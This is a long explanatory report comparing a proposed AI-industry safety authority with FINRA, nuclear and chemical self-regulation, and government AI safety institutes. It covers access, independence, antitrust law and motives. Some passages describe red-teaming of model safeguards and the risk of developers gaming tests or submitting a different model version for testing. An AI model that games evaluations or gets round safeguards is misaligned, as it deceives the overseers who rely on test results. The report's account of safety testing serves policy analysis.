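The power to discipline members could be the largest difference between the authority and the Forum, but it is also the least certain. Stan notes that the reports do not describe the authority's enforcement powers. If it has none, it will resemble the Forum with more detailed guidance and fewer members. Microsoft, Amazon and Meta are not among the companies reported to be creating it.

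### How the brokers' regulator works

Hassabis's model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American brokers. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises it. Suppose a new firm wants to sell shares to the public:

1. **Membership.** The firm registers with the SEC, and the law requires nearly all firms of this kind to join FINRA. It pays fees, and its staff must pass examinations.
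2. **Rules.** FINRA writes rules for its members, for example that brokers must not trade excessively in a client's account to earn commissions. It submits proposed rules to the SEC, which publishes them for comment and can reject them.
3. **Examinations.** FINRA's staff inspect the firm and can demand its records. They might notice that one broker has bought and sold the same pensioner's shares 60 times in a year.
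4. **Penalties.** FINRA can fine the firm or the broker, suspend them or expel them. They can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. An expelled firm can no longer do most business with the public.
5. **Supervision.** The SEC inspects FINRA itself and can act against it if it neglects its duties.

| Feature of FINRA | Hassabis's proposal, July 2026 | Reported plan, September 2026 |
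|---|---|---|
| Compulsory membership | Voluntary testing at first, a legal condition of release later | No legal obligation |
| Rule-making | Yes, for tests and benchmarks | Yes, for tests, incident reports and auditors |
| Examinations | Yes, of models before release | By outside organisations; members disagree about testing by the authority itself |
| Fines and expulsion | No fines mentioned, but a failed model could not enter the American market | Unknown |
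| Government supervision | Yes | None at the start |

The reported plan therefore has one of FINRA's five features and part of another. The missing features depend on one another. FINRA can enforce a large fine because a firm that quits FINRA to avoid paying must also leave the securities business. A developer that disliked a ruling by the authority could resign from it and release its model anyway.

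Foreign developers would have even less reason to cooperate. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* points out that access to the American market was the only incentive Hassabis offered them, and a body without government backing can't control that access. The body could still test open-weight models from China, but only after their release.

FINRA's own history shows why even a self-regulator with compulsory membership and strong powers needs government supervision. In 1996 the SEC censured its predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, for failing to police the dealers on the Nasdaq stock market. Many dealers had avoided quoting certain prices, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide and cost investors money. The association had allowed the dealers, its most important members, too much influence over its enforcement.

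### Nuclear operators and chemical companies

Other industries have tried to regulate themselves after a disaster, with very different results. American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) describes their motive in its title. Another serious accident at any plant could have turned the public against every operator, so each company's future depended on how safely the others ran their plants.

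INPO sent teams of experienced people, many from other operators, to inspect and rate each plant. At a private yearly meeting, chief executives learned how their plants compared with everyone else's. A bad rating embarrassed them in front of people they knew and could affect what their company paid for insurance.

Peer pressure was sometimes not enough without a regulator that could close a plant. Rees describes how INPO recognised problems early at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania and criticised them repeatedly, but the owner did little. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the government regulator, shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then criticised the company's management in a letter to its directors, and the top executives soon left.

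Safety at American nuclear plants improved considerably in INPO's first decade, and Rees gives the institute much of the credit. How much INPO deserves is hard to say, because the government also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and there was no comparable group of plants outside INPO.

The chemical industry provides a comparison. In 1985, a year after a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, the Canadian industry's trade association created Responsible Care, a programme of safety and environmental practices. Its American counterpart adopted the programme in 1988. Members had to adopt the programme's codes, but the association did not at first require outside inspections or impose explicit penalties for ignoring the codes.

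Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, examined whether the programme had reduced pollution. They used the toxic releases that factories had to report to the government, giving more weight to more poisonous chemicals. They compared each factory's emissions with those expected for its size and industry, so that large plants did not look dirty just because of their size. They then compared companies inside and outside the programme over several years.

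Members improved more slowly than non-members. The companies that joined also tended to pollute more than similar companies. King and Lenox suggest that such a programme, if it has no penalties, attracts companies that want the good name without doing the work. The study is limited because it measured only emissions, and Responsible Care also covered matters such as preventing accidents and talking to neighbours. But cutting pollution was one of the programme's main aims, and these figures show no sign that membership helped.

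Both industries feared that one company's disaster would hurt everyone. The nuclear operators also had inspections of every plant, consequences for bad results, and a government regulator that could shut a plant down. Responsible Care had none of these when King and Lenox studied it. A shared fear of disaster therefore doesn't seem to be enough by itself.

The AI companies share that fear, since an accident with one company's model could bring harsh laws for all of them. The planned authority might also have auditors to act as inspectors, but it would have no regulator behind it at the start, and its penalties are unknown. The nuclear example is also less encouraging because the AI companies compete more directly. In INPO's early years, most operators sold electricity in their own regions and had little reason to hide good ideas from one another. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic sell similar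 products to the same customers, so if one is delayed by a month, the other two could benefit.

### The cartel charge and competition law

On 13 September, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs rules but objects to his largest competitors writing them. He argues that calls for stricter safety could help these companies keep their lead, according to InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026).

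The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says "nobody in the world knows what happens next"* suggests that Hassabis avoided this charge, because his rules would exempt start-ups and universities whose models are not at the frontier. The exemption helps a small company, but only until it catches up. If Cohere built a model as good as its rivals' best, it would have to wait up to 30 days and pass tests that its rivals had helped to write, and it would have little way of knowing whether those tests were fair.

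Gomez has a commercial interest too, and he has not shown that the three companies are fixing prices or shutting anyone out. His complaint is still a good reason to give smaller developers a vote on the rules. Hassabis wanted representatives of open-source AI on the board. The reports on the authority do not mention seats for smaller companies.

The authority could also be sued under competition law. In 1961, in *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas*, the US Supreme Court allowed a manufacturer of gas heaters to sue a trade association that had refused its product a seal of approval. The manufacturer alleged that its competitors had influenced the tests, and that gas companies would not supply heaters without the seal. An AI developer could make a similar claim if large customers refused to buy any model that the authority had not approved.

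FINRA's members have more protection from antitrust claims because a government agency supervises them. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court ruled that brokers could lawfully fix their commissions under the exchange's rules because the SEC had the power to supervise the rates. In most industries, fixing rates this way would be illegal. An authority without government oversight could not use this defence. Giving up on federal supervision may have made the companies' plan quicker to launch but also easier to challenge in court.

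Shared safety tests are easier to defend under antitrust law than a shared slowdown, because tests can make products better, while an agreement to release fewer or weaker models limits what customers can buy. InfoCom reports that lawyers have warned that coordination between the large developers could count as such a limit. Amodei wanted the government to consider an exemption for cooperation on safety, but Lehane said the companies did not need one. Four consumers are already suing over an alleged slowdown pact, and they based their complaint on the companies' public statements (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). If the authority adopted Hassabis's idea of coordinating a slowdown, it would invite more such lawsuits.

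The government is unlikely to offer a broad exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said he would be "deeply suspicious" of such requests and that the companies' behaviour sounded like "moat digging", or building barriers against competitors. Two senators have proposed a narrow exemption for sharing information about cyber and biological threats, loss of control over AI systems, and attempts by Chinese companies to steal data. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* cites a report that Congress has added this exemption to the annual defence bill. As described, it would protect the Forum's exchange of warnings much better than it would protect an authority that sets tests and disciplines its members.

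### Speed, expertise and money

The companies can reasonably argue that, without their authority, there may be none for some time. Congress has debated AI laws for years without passing a general one for frontier models. If three companies agree on a set of tests this winter, they can apply them to their next models without waiting for a vote. They also employ many of the people who best know how to draw out a model's hidden abilities, and an outside body that ignored these employees would write worse tests.

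Good tests are also expensive. The British institute's hardest cyber range took five months to build. Hassabis wants the tests updated perhaps every quarter, which would require a large permanent staff. If each of the three companies paid the authority $50 million a year, it would have fifteen times CAISI's reported budget of $10 million.

That money would also make the authority dependent on the companies it judges. FINRA's members pay for their regulator too, but they can't stop paying and stay in business. If one of the three companies quit over a bad result, the authority would lose a third of its income.

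## Access, independence and influence compared

The planned authority would need developers' money, whereas the government institutes get theirs from taxpayers. Most of the institutes still need developers to give them access to their models.

| Body | Legal basis | Who pays | How it gets models | What it publishes | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Private business league | Member companies | It doesn't; members test their own | Briefs and technical reports, but not what members tell each other | Nothing |
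| UK AISI | Part of the Cabinet Office, with no law of its own | British taxpayers | Voluntary agreements; downloads of open-weight models | Methods, trends and results for some named models | Nothing |
| CAISI | Part of NIST, with no law of its own | American taxpayers | Voluntary agreements; downloads of open-weight models | Guidelines; evaluations of named models until officials stopped them in 2026 | Nothing |
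| EU AI Office | The AI Act | European taxpayers | Requests, backed by a power to demand access | Guidance and the code of practice | Documents, access, changes to a model, its withdrawal from the EU market, and fines |
| The Network | Joint statements by its members | Member governments | Mostly models already released | Reports on joint tests and advice on methods | Nothing |
| Proposed authority | None yet | Probably the member companies | Undecided | Standards and guidelines, according to reports | Unknown, but nothing by law |

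Even full legal powers may not help a body learn much if it doesn't know what to ask for, and a body with no power to compel developers may still learn a lot if they cooperate.

### What testers need from a developer

Testers need time with the model before release, versions of it with reduced safeguards, and technical detail about how the developer protects it. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describe what good access involves.

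Testers need time before launch because the developer has to fix what they find, and they then have to check that the fixes work. A later test can find the same flaws, but eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* points out that it comes too late for the developer to change the safeguards before launch. The British institute began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025, two months before ChatGPT Agent was released and three months before GPT-5. The two teams met about once a week, and OpenAI strengthened the safeguards between rounds.

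Versions with reduced safeguards show what a model can do when it doesn't refuse. They also help testers judge how serious a jailbreak is. If a jailbroken model gives a vague answer to a dangerous question, testers can put the same question to a version without safeguards. If that answer is just as vague, the model probably doesn't know much, but if it is detailed and correct, the safeguards are still limiting the jailbroken model's answers. Anthropic supplied a range of versions, from completely unprotected to fully protected, so that testers could start with the easiest to break and work up to the hardest.

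Technical detail helps testers decide what to try next. Anthropic showed them the scores that its filters gave to each request, so a tester whose attack was blocked could also see whether it came closer to succeeding than the one before. OpenAI let the British testers read its internal policies on biological misuse and the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations.

This access makes the testers stronger than a real attacker. OpenAI also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts, and it said the British testers had found some failures that would have been much harder for outsiders to find. A developer that gives generous access may therefore have a longer list of known flaws than a more secretive rival with a worse model.

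Neither company mentioned training data among the things it shared. The Ada Lovelace Institute had complained in 2024 that testers couldn't examine this data, which makes it harder to predict what dangerous abilities a model might have.

### Complaints about broken promises

According to TIME's *Ground zero for AI safety*, Rishi Sunak obtained the original promise of early access in 2023, when he met the heads of three AI companies and each agreed to give the British government its latest models before release. The companies were Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, as Morrison reported in the *New Statesman* that June.

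By the spring of 2024, the promise seemed to be failing. The Center for AI Safety wrote in its newsletter, citing Politico, that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not shared their models with the British institute before release. Only Google DeepMind had done so.

The companies' view comes from unnamed people close to them, whom the Financial Times quoted in February. According to China Daily's summary, they said the companies had no legal duty to change or delay a product because of the UK AI Security Institute's tests, and urged the institute to work faster. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, replied that companies had agreed to testing by governments before release and that the institute was "putting that into practice". In May the institute said it had tested one frontier model before deployment and had seen "real engagement" from the leading companies.

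The institute's statement doesn't contradict the press reports, since one early test could have taken place even if three developers provided nothing. It is harder to decide whether those developers broke their word, because nobody published the exact terms of the promise, and the Bletchley statement on testing didn't specify them either.

Access improved later that year. By November the institute had tested 16 models (Hersey, 2024, *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year*), at least some of which the public could already use. Officials said that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had come forward because the institute was "world leading". But they also said that a promised law, which Britain still has not passed, would make it easier to bring in more companies.

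#### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google, which had reportedly kept its promise in 2024, was criticised in 2025 for releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March without a safety report. It had pledged at the White House in 2023 to publish one for each significant new model, and according to Fortune (2025) the pledge almost certainly covered this one. At the Seoul summit in 2024, Google had also promised to explain whether and how outsiders, such as government institutes, took part in its testing.

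Google published a short report 22 days after the release. On 28 April it added a 17-page document that detailed specific evaluations and mentioned outside testers without naming them.

On 29 August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). The campaign group PauseAI organised their open letter, in which they asked Google to set a timetable for future reports and adopt a more sensible definition of deployment. Google had called the release "experimental", and Tulsee Doshi, who ran the Gemini product, had said the report would come with the full launch. But the company had already offered the model to hundreds of millions of free users.

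Google told TIME that it was keeping its public commitments and that the British institute had tested the model. It also said it had given the institute the model only after releasing it.

The parliamentarians were right about the reporting. Google had promised to explain governments' role in its tests, and it did so five months late, in answer to a journalist. The Seoul promise is a weaker basis for the complaint about late access. As TIME describes it, the promise was about disclosing outside tests, so a company could keep it by admitting that no government had tested the model in time. Google's agreement with Sunak is a better basis for that complaint, but its terms are unknown.

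Other companies had acted much like Google. TIME noted that xAI had published no safety report for Grok 4, and that OpenAI had taken 22 days to publish one for Deep Research. PauseAI's British director said the group chose Google partly because DeepMind is headquartered in London. In September 2026 Anthropic left the institute out of its tests of Mythos 5.1. Google had reportedly given the institute early access in 2024, and Anthropic had done so in 2025, so past cooperation seems a poor guide to whether the institute will get access to the next model.

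### Independence from developers

An institute that relies on voluntary access has a reason to stay on good terms with developers, because a developer can respond to a damning report on one model by withholding the next. In May 2024 the British institute published test results but declined to say which companies' models it had tested, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*.

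The UK AI Safety Institute later became bolder. In November 2024, its joint report with its US counterpart described weaknesses in the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Anthropic went on working with both institutes. There is no public evidence that any developer has withheld a model to punish an institute. Fear of losing access could still influence how testers word a report, and outsiders would have no way of noticing.

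American testers may come to depend on developers for more than models. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promises staff to work alongside government evaluators and a "significant compute allocation" for government testing and research. The offer is generous for an institute as small as CAISI. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts its funding this year at about $15 million, with $10 million from Congress and the rest from half of a $10 million loan that it can spend over two years. But if CAISI builds its tests around computers that Anthropic pays for, it will find it harder to manage without them.

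#### Staff

The institutes hire from the companies they test because few other employers teach people to work with frontier models. Several of the British institute's leaders came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These hires know what a developer is likely to have overlooked, but they may also have friends at their former company, own shares in it or hope to go back.

Selling shares in a developer removes only part of a tester's conflict of interest. Collin Burns gave up his Anthropic equity to become CAISI's director, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, but the White House removed him within days over his ties to the company. Conflicts over future jobs are harder to prevent. A government could bar testers from joining a developer for a year after leaving, but many good candidates might then refuse the post. No public case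 shows that a tester's former or future employer affected a result.

#### Who decides what the public hears

Most of what the public knows about the flaws the two institutes found in 2025 comes from the developers. OpenAI and Anthropic published their accounts on the same day, and both presented the work as a success. The UK AI Security Institute said it was pleased that the companies had shared them. The accounts are informative, but each company chose what to include. Public descriptions of the testing agreements don't make clear whether a developer can delay or edit an institute's own report.

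The US government has restricted publication more than any developer is known to have done. In June 2026, Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, Hindustan Times' reprint of a Wall Street Journal article. The Journal also reported that OpenAI and other companies whose models CAISI tests had defended it to officials.

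The administration has been just as reluctant to explain its new testing framework. In September it agreed to give documents to the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit that had sued for them under freedom of information law. But in November it declined to produce key ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

Governments also want the AI industry to grow. Transformer reports that some members of Congress have considered moving CAISI out of the Commerce Department because the department's main task, promoting economic growth, could conflict with testing. Britain's Cabinet Office, with its two AI roles, has a similar problem.

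### The Ada Lovelace Institute's critique

Better access and more independence would not have satisfied the Ada Lovelace Institute. In May 2024 it argued that even good tests of a model cannot show that people can use it safely. Its researchers had spoken to dozens of specialists in companies, universities and civil society. They set out the argument in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024) and published a full report, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024), that July. They raised three objections to the tests themselves:

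- **Developers can cheat.** They can train a model on the test questions or choose the tests that make it look best.
- **Products change.** A small update can alter a model's behaviour or override its safety features, so a result for one version may not hold for the next. A developer could even submit one version for testing and sell another.
- **Safety depends on use.** A test of GPT-4 reveals little about an app built on GPT-4, because the people using the app and the setting they use it in also affect what goes wrong.

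They also objected that the institutes had no power to stop a release. They compared AI models with medicines, which a company can't sell until a regulator approves them, and concluded that testing is "only meaningful" if there is a similar power to block releases. They wanted a law that would let the British institute and other regulators demand models and training data and block unsafe products. They thought such a system would cost more than £100 million a year, which the industry might have to pay through fees.

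The UK AI Security Institute had already conceded part of this criticism. It said its results were only a snapshot and didn't label any system safe or unsafe, and it described evaluation as a "new and rapidly evolving science". These caveats are a good answer to the charge that it promises too much, but they don't address the complaint that it has no power.

Later tests have addressed some of the objections. CAISI used unpublished questions to test DeepSeek, which makes cheating harder. The British testers examined OpenAI's safeguards repeatedly across two launches, and tested the whole product as well as the model's replies. But nobody at either institute was studying, for example, whether doctors make worse decisions when they rely on a chatbot. The British government leaves such questions to each sector's regulator.

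The comparison with medicines is also imperfect because a regulator approves a drug for particular illnesses, while a general-purpose model has thousands of uses. If safety depends on use, as the Ada Lovelace Institute says, no regulator could know that a model was safe before anyone had decided how to use it. The comparison works better for products with a specific use, such as a chatbot sold to hospitals. A regulator could still block a model that was plainly too dangerous for any public use.

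### What the tests have changed

Testing a new model can teach a country more about a danger, make the product safer or change a decision to release it. For example, if an institute finds that a model can plan an attack on a water company, ministers might warn the water companies, and the developer might add a filter that blocks such requests or postpone the launch. Any of these can happen without the others, and the evidence for them is very uneven.

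#### Knowing more

The evidence is strongest here. The British institute's tests since 2023 let officials track how fast models are improving. The UK government highlighted that in 2025 a model completed an expert-level cyber task for the first time, the kind of task that can require up to ten years of experience. When Claude Mythos Preview did even better in 2026, ministers wrote to business leaders within weeks.

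Knowledge doesn't always reach the people who make decisions. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's newest models days before the American government restricted them in June 2026, and that its findings had little influence on what happened.

#### Making a product safer

Three cases from 2025 are well documented:

- CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day of hearing about them.
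- The British institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, including those of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI made a range of changes in response.
- Both institutes found flaws in Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, a system that spots and blocks jailbreaks, before and after Anthropic deployed it with its models. Anthropic corrected flaws they found, and in one case redesigned the system instead of repairing a single fault.

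The accounts come from the companies, which had an interest in showing that voluntary cooperation works. But the accounts name the institutes, and the British institute publicly welcomed both. OpenAI also relayed that institute's view that OpenAI's safeguards were "substantially strengthened" by the end. Neither company published figures showing how much its safeguards had improved.

These cases count against the Ada Lovelace Institute's claim that testing is only meaningful with a power to block. Testers found flaws and developers fixed them, with no law requiring it. It helped that the fixes were in the developers' own interest, since no company wants strangers to take over its customers' accounts. An expensive fix, or one that made the product much less useful, would be a harder test of voluntary cooperation.

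The British institute now appears to have more effect of this kind than CAISI. Transformer notes that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic released with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by CAISI, though CAISI may have found flaws that the companies didn't mention. The British institute has more than three times as many staff as CAISI.

Other government agencies can have the same effect. Anthropic built a filter for conversations about nuclear weapons with the US National Nuclear Security Administration and began using it on Claude. Anthropic said it would share the method through the Frontier Model Forum so that other developers could copy it. The Forum could claim some credit if they did, but it has not publicly named a product that a member changed because of its work.

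#### Changing a decision to release

No public record up to early December 2026 shows a developer delaying or stopping a release because of an institute's finding. Two American cases from June 2026 resemble this only superficially.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days later the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality quickly enough, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government had imposed the controls after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic said that many weaker models could find the same software flaws, but it still trained a new filter. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

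Amazon's researchers, not CAISI's, had made the discovery. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards, and according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". That verdict may have helped Anthropic get its models back, though Transformer gives more weight to pressure from the Treasury secretary and the White House chief of staff. CAISI's own account would help settle the matter, but officials had told it to stop publishing assessments.

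On 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6*. The company had shown officials what the models could do. Sam Altman said that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea", but he didn't like the government "picking the customers". Neither he nor the company mentioned a finding by CAISI, and Transformer describes the center as only peripherally involved. In both cases a government changed who could use a model, but the institute's tests are not known to have been the reason.

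A developer could have delayed a launch by a week to fix a flaw that the UK institute found, and neither would have had to announce it. A cancelled launch would be more surprising, because no developer has agreed to wait for an institute's approval. The EU AI Office can have a model restricted or withdrawn against the developer's wishes, but it has had that power only since August 2026.

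## Why the bodies were created: the competing accounts

Most of these bodies have no power to stop a release and depend on access that developers can withdraw. Whether that counts as a failure depends on what the founders wanted. People have offered at least six explanations:

- governments knew too little about AI;
- competing companies needed a way to cooperate on safety;
- companies wanted to keep regulators away, or to steer them;
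- states wanted security and an edge over their rivals;
- a community worried about catastrophe had placed its ideas and people in the right offices;
- governments wanted prestige and copied one another.

### Motive, stated purpose and function

A founder's motive is their reason for wanting the body to exist. The stated purpose is what the founders announced, and the function is what the staff do. For example, a mayor might open a museum to get re-elected and announce that it will educate children, while its staff mostly serve tourists.

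The renamings show that a body's stated purpose can change while its work stays much the same. In 2025 the British and American institutes and the Network all dropped "safety" from their names, and the American institute was given the new aim of helping American companies innovate. Both institutes kept testing models for dangerous capabilities, and the Network kept comparing testing methods.

A body's mission statement is therefore poor evidence of what it does, and its founders' motives are hard to infer from its daily work. Later governments may also keep a body for reasons its founders did not have. Trump's officials inherited the American institute and used it to test Chinese models, but that use does not show what Biden's officials wanted in 2023.

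### Governments knew too little

Two years before the first institutes, *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) argued that governments handled AI badly partly because they lacked detailed, timely information about it. Governments use inflation figures to manage the economy and traffic counts to plan roads, but for AI they mostly consulted experts occasionally, which was too slow.

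Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to do much of the measuring themselves. Officials would then get answers to their own questions, the state would gain people who understood the technology, and it would depend less on outsiders. As a precedent, they pointed to NIST, which in 2019 had tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems and found large differences in how well the systems worked for different groups.

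They also predicted that if governments did nothing, companies would release harmful products that officials had no tools to deal with. Surprised politicians would pass hurried, badly informed laws, and companies would then fund their own measurement schemes, designed around commercial interests.

If the institutes were created mainly to remedy a lack of knowledge, we would expect them to employ scientists, spend most of their effort on measurement and report to policymakers. The British and American institutes fit this description well. The British government's stated aim of minimising surprise could have come from the 2021 paper. Shortly before the Bletchley summit, Sunak asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand, and offered the taskforce as the answer.

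The British government's negotiations with developers are better evidence of why it created its body than the speeches are. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), officials first asked for the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The companies refused because handing over the weights would mean handing over the product. Officials dropped the request and then negotiated over whether companies could spy on the tests, fearing that a company able to watch them could adjust its model to pass.

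In the compromise, the companies agreed not to log the tests or require individual testers to identify themselves. The testers agreed to keep classified information out of their questions and to ask about a harmless virus instead of a dangerous one, because a model that can plan advanced experiments on one can do so on the other. The government had started by asking for the companies' most valuable property, which it would have been unlikely to do if it only wanted to look busy.

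However, the institutes differ from the 2021 proposal in the access they sought and the risks they focused on. Whittlestone and Clark expected governments to test products already on sale, with the same access as an ordinary customer, and explicitly did not ask for privileged access to company information. Their examples were facial recognition, faked videos, biased software and recommendation systems that radicalise people. The institutes tried to get models before release and concentrated on weapons, hacking and loss of control. Governments' ignorance explains why they wanted to measure something, but not why they chose to measure these risks first.

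One answer is that by 2023 the gap in officials' knowledge had moved to general-purpose models, which had improved quickly, and the next ones were the hardest to learn about. *The Closing Window* (2026) makes a similar argument, that if officials cannot see into development, a company could train a catastrophically dangerous model before any of them knew it existed. This is a good reason to want early access, but it depends on believing that models might become catastrophically dangerous, and many experts on facial recognition or biased software would have put other problems first.

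### Companies were caught in a race

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI, considered the problem from the companies' side in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They assumed that testing a system properly takes time and money, that the first company to release a new kind of system gains an advantage, and that customers can't easily tell a safe system from an unsafe one. Many of the people an unsafe system harms aren't customers. Under these conditions, each company has a reason to cut its safety work to get ahead, even if it would prefer that no company did.

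Suppose two companies are about to release similar models, and each can spend three months on safety tests or skip them. The table shows invented profits in millions of dollars.

| | B tests | B skips the tests |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | A earns 60, B earns 60 | A earns 10, B earns 80 |
| **A skips the tests** | A earns 80, B earns 10 | A earns 30, B earns 30 |

If B tests, A earns 80 by skipping and 60 by testing. If B skips, A earns 30 by skipping and 10 by testing. A therefore earns more by skipping, whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both skip and earn 30 each, although each would have earned 60 if both had tested.

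Now suppose that large customers start asking for test results, so a company that skips the tests alone earns 50 instead of 80. If *p* is the probability that B tests, A should test when

60*p* + 10(1 − *p*) > 50*p* + 30(1 − *p*),

which is true when *p* is more than two thirds. If A is 80% sure of B, testing is worth 50 on average and skipping 46. If A is only 50% sure, testing is worth 35 and skipping 40. The companies need both a smaller reward for cheating and enough trust in each other.

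Askell and colleagues list five things that make cooperation more likely: trust, a larger gain when everyone cooperates, a smaller loss for a company that is careful alone, a smaller gain for one that cheats, and a larger loss when everyone cheats.

Shared safety work has a similar problem. If a good biological test costs $6 million to build and is worth $4 million to each of two companies, neither will build it alone. If they split the cost, each comes out $1 million ahead. But each would do even better if the other paid for everything, so they need an arrangement that commits both.

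A body founded for these reasons should include all the close competitors, collect money from each, share tests and warnings, and let members check that the others are keeping their commitments. The Frontier Model Forum does some of this. Members commit to three years of support and exchange jailbreaks, and the founders' fund has paid for tests that all of them can use. The paper dates from 2019, so people at one of the four founding companies were arguing for cooperation long before the White House asked for anything.

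But the Forum does little to reduce the reward for cheating. It has no known inspections or penalties, and xAI is not a member. Cost doesn't convincingly explain the Forum either, because any one member could easily provide its entire revenue of $3 million. A company can't get promises from its competitors on its own, but the Forum's members have promised each other rather little.

Askell and colleagues' work supports a partial defence of the Forum. Companies that deal with each other repeatedly can start with small favours and build up trust, so a weak first version doesn't prove that the founders were insincere. Competition law also limited what the members could agree. But Askell and colleagues think drug companies don't race to the bottom on safety mainly because regulation, liability and customers have made carelessness expensive. A company that accepted this analysis would have a reason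 to want regulation as well as an industry body.

### Companies wanted to forestall or shape regulation

Regulatory capture, the bending of rules towards the firms they are meant to govern, can happen without bribes. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that regulation drifts towards the preferences of a concentrated industry because the industry has more money and more at stake than the scattered public. The drift is stronger where technology changes quickly, companies know much more than regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources, all of which are true of frontier AI.

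Critics of the companies make two accusations. One is that companies set up voluntary bodies so that governments would not pass laws. The other is that large companies want laws because they can afford to comply and small ones can't. When Aidan Gomez spoke of a cartel in 2026, he was closer to the second accusation. A company trying to prevent regulation can be expected to praise voluntary testing and oppose compulsory testing, while one trying to keep out competitors can be expected to support compulsory rules, particularly expensive ones.

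There is a good deal of evidence that companies wanted to influence the rules. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied the AI hearings a Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024 and found that participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. They used their account of AI's past and future to argue for particular kinds of governance and dismiss others. According to the AI Now Institute, Sam Altman testified that regulation was "essential" but was lobbying against a minor safety provision fifteen months later. By 2025 the industry had political funds of $100 million, and Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* names OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, among the backers of the network behind one campaign.

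Industries have also long used voluntary bodies to hold off the state. Askell and colleagues themselves note that industries sometimes self-regulate to pre-empt government. The Forum appeared five days after its founders accepted commitments at the White House that were to last until regulation arrived.

That timing has an innocent explanation, though, since the government had asked the companies in those commitments to establish or join a forum. If the companies hoped to prevent binding rules, they had limited success. President Biden imposed reporting duties three months later, and the EU passed its AI Act. The reporting duties ended because Trump won an election, and nobody has shown that the Forum played any part.

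*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) disputes the accusation that companies want rules to keep out competitors. It argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied for such barriers in recent decades and have more often exploited existing rules. It also warns that many other interest groups could capture a central regulator. The industry's past isn't conclusive, however, because few earlier products cost as much to build as a frontier model.

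Critics should say in advance what would change their minds. If they treat support for a law as evidence that a company wants to exclude competitors, and opposition as evidence that it wants to escape regulation, nothing the company does could count in its favour. A fairer test is who has to pay to comply. A rule that exempts small developers until their models are as capable as the largest companies' protects incumbents less than a licence fee that everyone must pay.

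The capture account explains the government institutes better if it doesn't assume that companies planned them. The British institute would have been open to company influence even if no company had helped create it and every founder had wanted only to protect the public. After the dispute over weights, according to TIME, officials believed it was far more important to keep the companies friendly than to antagonise them. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, said such a relationship was hard to avoid in "a purely voluntary regime".

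Personal ties also make people suspicious. ACOBA's *Business Appointment Application* (2025) records that Sunak sought official advice that year on taking a paid post as a senior adviser to Anthropic, one of the three companies whose chiefs had promised him early access to models in 2023. The appointment will make his account of those years easier to doubt, although it came more than a year after he left office and nothing in the record suggests that he had it in mind at Bletchley.

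### States wanted security and advantage

Ministers gave security as a reason from the beginning. In the same speech before the Bletchley summit, Sunak said that only governments could properly assess risks to national security.

National advantage was another, equally visible motive in Britain. According to *Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom*, the government published a white paper in March 2023 intended to make the country an "AI superpower". That year the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank founded by the former prime minister, recommended that the new taskforce report directly to the prime minister. The institute wanted Britain to lead in safe AI, with rules that would attract talented people and companies.

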